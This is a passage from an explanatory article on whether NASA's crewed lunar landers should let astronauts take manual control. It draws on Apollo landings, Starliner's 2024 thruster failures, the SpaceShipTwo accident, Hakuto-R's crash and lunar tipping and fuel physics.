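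The OIG pointed out that SpaceX had years of experience with the cargo version of Dragon before it carried people. The original cargo capsule reached the station 20 times, which rules out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. That is weak evidence by airline standards, and weaker still for docking, because those capsules stopped a short distance from the station and a robotic arm pulled them in. Crew Dragon had docked only once without a crew before astronauts flew in it.

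Starship will have an even shorter record. SpaceX has to land one on the Moon without a crew first, but one success would rule out only failure rates above 95%. The test vehicle can also leave out the life-support system and the elevator that takes astronauts down to the surface, so it will not weigh the same as the crewed lander. Differences in weight can affect an automatic system, as the YFQ-42A crash showed.

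A capsule approaching the station can also stop or back away if something looks wrong, while a lander close to the ground can't wait for long. The Dragon waiver is therefore a poor argument for granting one to the lander. The OIG recommended that NASA review the Dragon waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed.

### What Apollo crews flew by hand

Apollo crews used manual control on all six lunar landings. According to The Space Review, the OIG noted that backup manual controls "had to be engaged" each time, but "had to" is too strong. The commanders had trained to land by hand and expected to do so. None let the automatic program fly all the way to the surface, so nobody knows how many of those landings it would have completed safely.

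The crews also controlled less than the phrase "manual landing" suggests. A typical landing worked like this:

1. The guidance computer flew most of the descent, using gyroscopes, accelerometers and a landing radar.
2. As the landing site came into view, the computer displayed an angle. The commander looked through the matching mark on a scale in the window to see where the lander was heading, and could move the target by nudging the hand controller.
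3. For the last few hundred feet, the commander tilted the lander with the hand controller and used a switch to change its rate of descent by one foot per second at a time.
4. The computer read these inputs, fired the thrusters to hold the tilt, and adjusted the engine to hold the rate of descent.

| Task | Automatic landing | Landing by hand | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting craters and boulders | No sensor for it | Commander's eyes | Yes |
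| Measuring height and speed | Gyroscopes, accelerometers and radar | The same, plus the view outside | Partly |
| Choosing tilt and rate of descent | Guidance program | Commander | Yes |
| Turning commands into thrust | Guidance computer | Guidance computer | No |
| Producing thrust | Thrusters and descent engine | The same | No |

This arrangement would meet the minimum in NASA's current standard, because the commander bypassed the guidance program and could fly anywhere the lander could reach. It is not the most robust design, because one computer ran both guidance and flight control.

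The Apollo lander had more independent controls. The crew could fire thrusters without the computer by pushing hard on the hand controller, and they could set the engine's throttle by hand. A second guidance system, with its own gyroscopes and computer, could fly them back to orbit but had no program for landing. The upper half of the lander also had its own engine and fuel for the return. The crew therefore had much more independent backup for abandoning a landing than for completing one.

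On Apollo 11 the computer was taking the lander towards a crater surrounded by boulders, and Neil Armstrong flew past them and landed with less than a minute's fuel left. His intervention helped because he had information the computer lacked. But his usual hand controls depended on the computer, which had become overloaded several times on the way down and recovered by restarting and dropping less important tasks. If it had stopped altogether, those controls would have stopped too, and the crew would probably have had to abort.

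People also rescued the Apollo 14 landing, though not by flying the spacecraft manually. A faulty switch was sending the computer a false command to abort. Engineers on Earth wrote a workaround, and the crew typed it into the computer before starting the descent. The landing radar then did not work until the crew switched its power off and on again. Both rescues depended on having enough time and on people who could tell that the data were wrong.

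On Apollo 15, the engine kicked up so much dust that the human pilot could not see the surface for the last few seconds of the landing. The lander came to rest partly in a small crater, tilted by about 11 degrees. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026), NASA requires the new landers to tolerate a tilt of only 8 degrees.

### Starliner in 2024 and SpaceShipTwo in 2014

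Two more recent flights can support opposite sides of this argument. On 6 June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule was approaching the space station with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, when five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters failed. For a time the capsule could not fully control its motion.

Wilmore flew by hand and kept the capsule steady near the station. Flight controllers on Earth then asked him to let go of the controls while they restarted the failed thrusters remotely. Four of the five thrusters eventually recovered, and the computer completed the docking.

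ArcaMax credits Starliner's manual control with helping the astronauts. That seems right, but Wilmore was using the same thrusters as the computer and could not have repaired them from his seat. He gave the flight controllers time to repair them, which he could do because the capsule was moving slowly relative to the station. If the same failures had occurred 200 feet above the Moon, no one on Earth would have had time to help.

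NASA brought Wilmore and Williams home in a Crew Dragon, and Starliner returned empty and landed safely under automatic control. In February 2026 NASA reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, according to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*.

SpaceShipTwo, a Virgin Galactic rocket plane intended for space tourists, broke up over California on 31 October 2014. Its tail could swing upwards to slow it during re-entry, and locks held the tail down during the climb. The crew were supposed to open the locks at Mach 1.4, but the co-pilot opened them just after Mach 0.8, when the force of the air was too great for the tail's actuators to resist. The tail swung up by itself and the aircraft broke apart within seconds. The co-pilot died, and the pilot was seriously injured.

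The NTSB put the main responsibility on Scaled Composites, which had designed and built the aircraft. The company had not considered that a pilot might open the locks too early, or protected the aircraft against it. The co-pilot was working from memory, under time pressure, with vibration and acceleration he had not felt recently. The locks had no automation for him to override, and nothing in the aircraft checked whether his command was safe.

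An interlock that kept the tail locked at unsafe speeds would have prevented the accident, but a lock that stuck shut could kill the crew, because they needed the tail to re-enter safely. They therefore opened the locks during the climb, when they could still shut down the motor before going too high if the locks jammed. Virgin Galactic later fitted a mechanical device that blocks the lever when moving it would be dangerous.

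NASA's standard would have required some such protection, since it does not allow one accidental action to cause a catastrophe, but it applies only to NASA missions. The FAA oversees private spaceflight, and Congress has restricted the agency's power to regulate the safety of people on board during what the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* calls a "learning period".

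Wilmore could try a control input, release the controls and try again, but nobody could put SpaceShipTwo's tail back once it began to move. An astronaut several thousand feet above the Moon is more like Wilmore, with time to correct a mistake. In the last 100 feet, a wrong control input could be as irreversible as the SpaceShipTwo co-pilot's.

### The case for a crew backup

The main reason to want manual control is that nobody knows how often the automatic landing will fail. New Space Economy reports that NASA accepts up to a one-in-40 chance of losing the crew during lunar operations, and that current estimates put Starship within that limit. NASA's Office of Inspector General was sceptical of such estimates because the early Apollo and Space Shuttle flights were more dangerous than their managers believed.

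By the earlier inequality, a high automation failure rate favours override. Suppose the automation fails dangerously on 10 of every 1,000 landings, and the crew would rescue three of those. Letting the crew take over then saves those three, even though they fail on the other seven. The gain would disappear if they also wrongly took over and crashed on three other landings in every 1,000.

Kelso (2026), a former Space Shuttle flight director who later managed the development of commercial lunar landers, argues in *Landing is only the beginning* that engineers should design lunar landers for sensor failures as well as for normal conditions. The uncrewed Japanese lander Hakuto-R crashed in April 2023 after its software rejected a correct height reading. The measured height had suddenly jumped by about three kilometres when the lander flew over the rim of a large crater, and the software treated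 the jump as a fault. The lander then behaved as though it was near the surface when it was still about five kilometres up, and descended slowly until it ran out of fuel.

An astronaut with a window would very likely have noticed a mistake of that size. NASA doesn't accept choosing among automatic options as manual control because, if the guidance system has the wrong altitude, every landing it offers will be wrong too.

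If a lander were disabled, NASA could not rescue its crew from space or from the surface, according to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*. Scientific American describes NASA's two very different landers as a form of redundancy. They protect the programme if one design fails, but they don't help astronauts who are already descending in one of them.

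### Could anyone fly a 171-foot lander better by hand?

The case against relies on the lander's shape and the Moon's gravity. Starship is 171 feet tall, compared with 53 feet for Blue Origin's lander and 23 for Apollo's. Slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, and the OIG warned that Starship's momentum could tip it over after landing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lander's centre of gravity is 60 feet up and its legs reach 20 feet out from the middle. If a leg catches while the lander is drifting sideways over level ground, a speed of about six feet per second is enough to tip it over. If it is drifting down an 8-degree slope, about three and a half feet per second is enough. These figures treat all the weight as being at the centre of gravity. On Earth, the same lander could drift about two and a half times as fast without tipping over, because gravity is stronger.

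Sideways drift is also slow to correct on the Moon. A hovering lander moves sideways by tilting, which gives it an acceleration of *g* × tan *θ*, where *g* is local gravity and *θ* is the angle of tilt. At a tilt of 10 degrees, stopping a drift of 10 feet per second would take under two seconds on Earth but about 11 seconds on the Moon. The pilot would then have to bring a 14-storey vehicle upright before it touched down.

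Meanwhile the engines burn fuel. Hovering for a time *t* uses up a fraction of the lander's mass equal to

1 − e^(−*gt*/*v*)

where *v* is the speed of the exhaust. If *v* is 3,600 metres per second, a minute of hovering costs about 2.7% of the lander's mass, or more than five tonnes for a 200-tonne vehicle. An Apollo commander who ran low still had a separate upper stage with its own fuel. Starship takes off again as one vehicle, so fuel that a pilot spends looking for a better spot may come out of the trip home.

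SpaceX has landed its tall Falcon 9 boosters automatically hundreds of times with nobody on board. The boosters cannot hover, because even at its lowest setting, one engine pushes harder than the nearly empty booster weighs. The computer therefore has to bring speed and height to zero at the same moment, which a person probably could not do reliably by hand. However, the boosters land on flat surfaces with help from GPS, and a lander at the lunar south pole will have neither.

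Automation can now also do part of what Armstrong did. China's uncrewed Chang'e landers pause about 100 metres up, scan the ground for craters and rocks, and pick a clear place to land. All four landing attempts have succeeded. At the Moon's south pole, where the Sun stays low and shadows are long, a laser scanner may see the ground better than an astronaut can.

These arguments are strong for about the last 100 feet, where a crew should normally leave a working computer alone. They are much weaker for the minutes before that, when the astronauts have time to compare the instruments with the view outside, choose another site, or abandon the landing. The astronauts also need some way to fly if guidance fails, since a clumsy landing by hand would still be better than a certain crash. Only a design that bypasses guidance gives them that, so NASA is right to insist on at least its minimum. If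 SpaceX's design doesn't provide it, a waiver to keep to the schedule would be hard to justify.

The crew would also need to be skilled at flying the lander manually. The Space Review reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was worried in 2025 that delays to Starship would leave too little time and equipment for training on its controls. Moon Monday, a newsletter on lunar exploration, contrasts Starship's limited manual controls with the training that Chinese astronauts have been doing. SpaceX has said it is building a working cabin for tests and crew training, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX, Blue Origin share new lunar landing profiles*, and Creech lists tests with crews among the company's progress.

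NASA could use those tests to answer much of the question before anyone flies. It could give crews simulated landings, some with failures and some without, and compare the results with how the automation does alone. The failures would have to come as a surprise and include the false readings and alarms that a real fault would cause, which Boeing left out when it tested pilots' responses to MCAS. The normal landings matter just as much, because they would show how often a crew takes over from a computer that was about to land safely.
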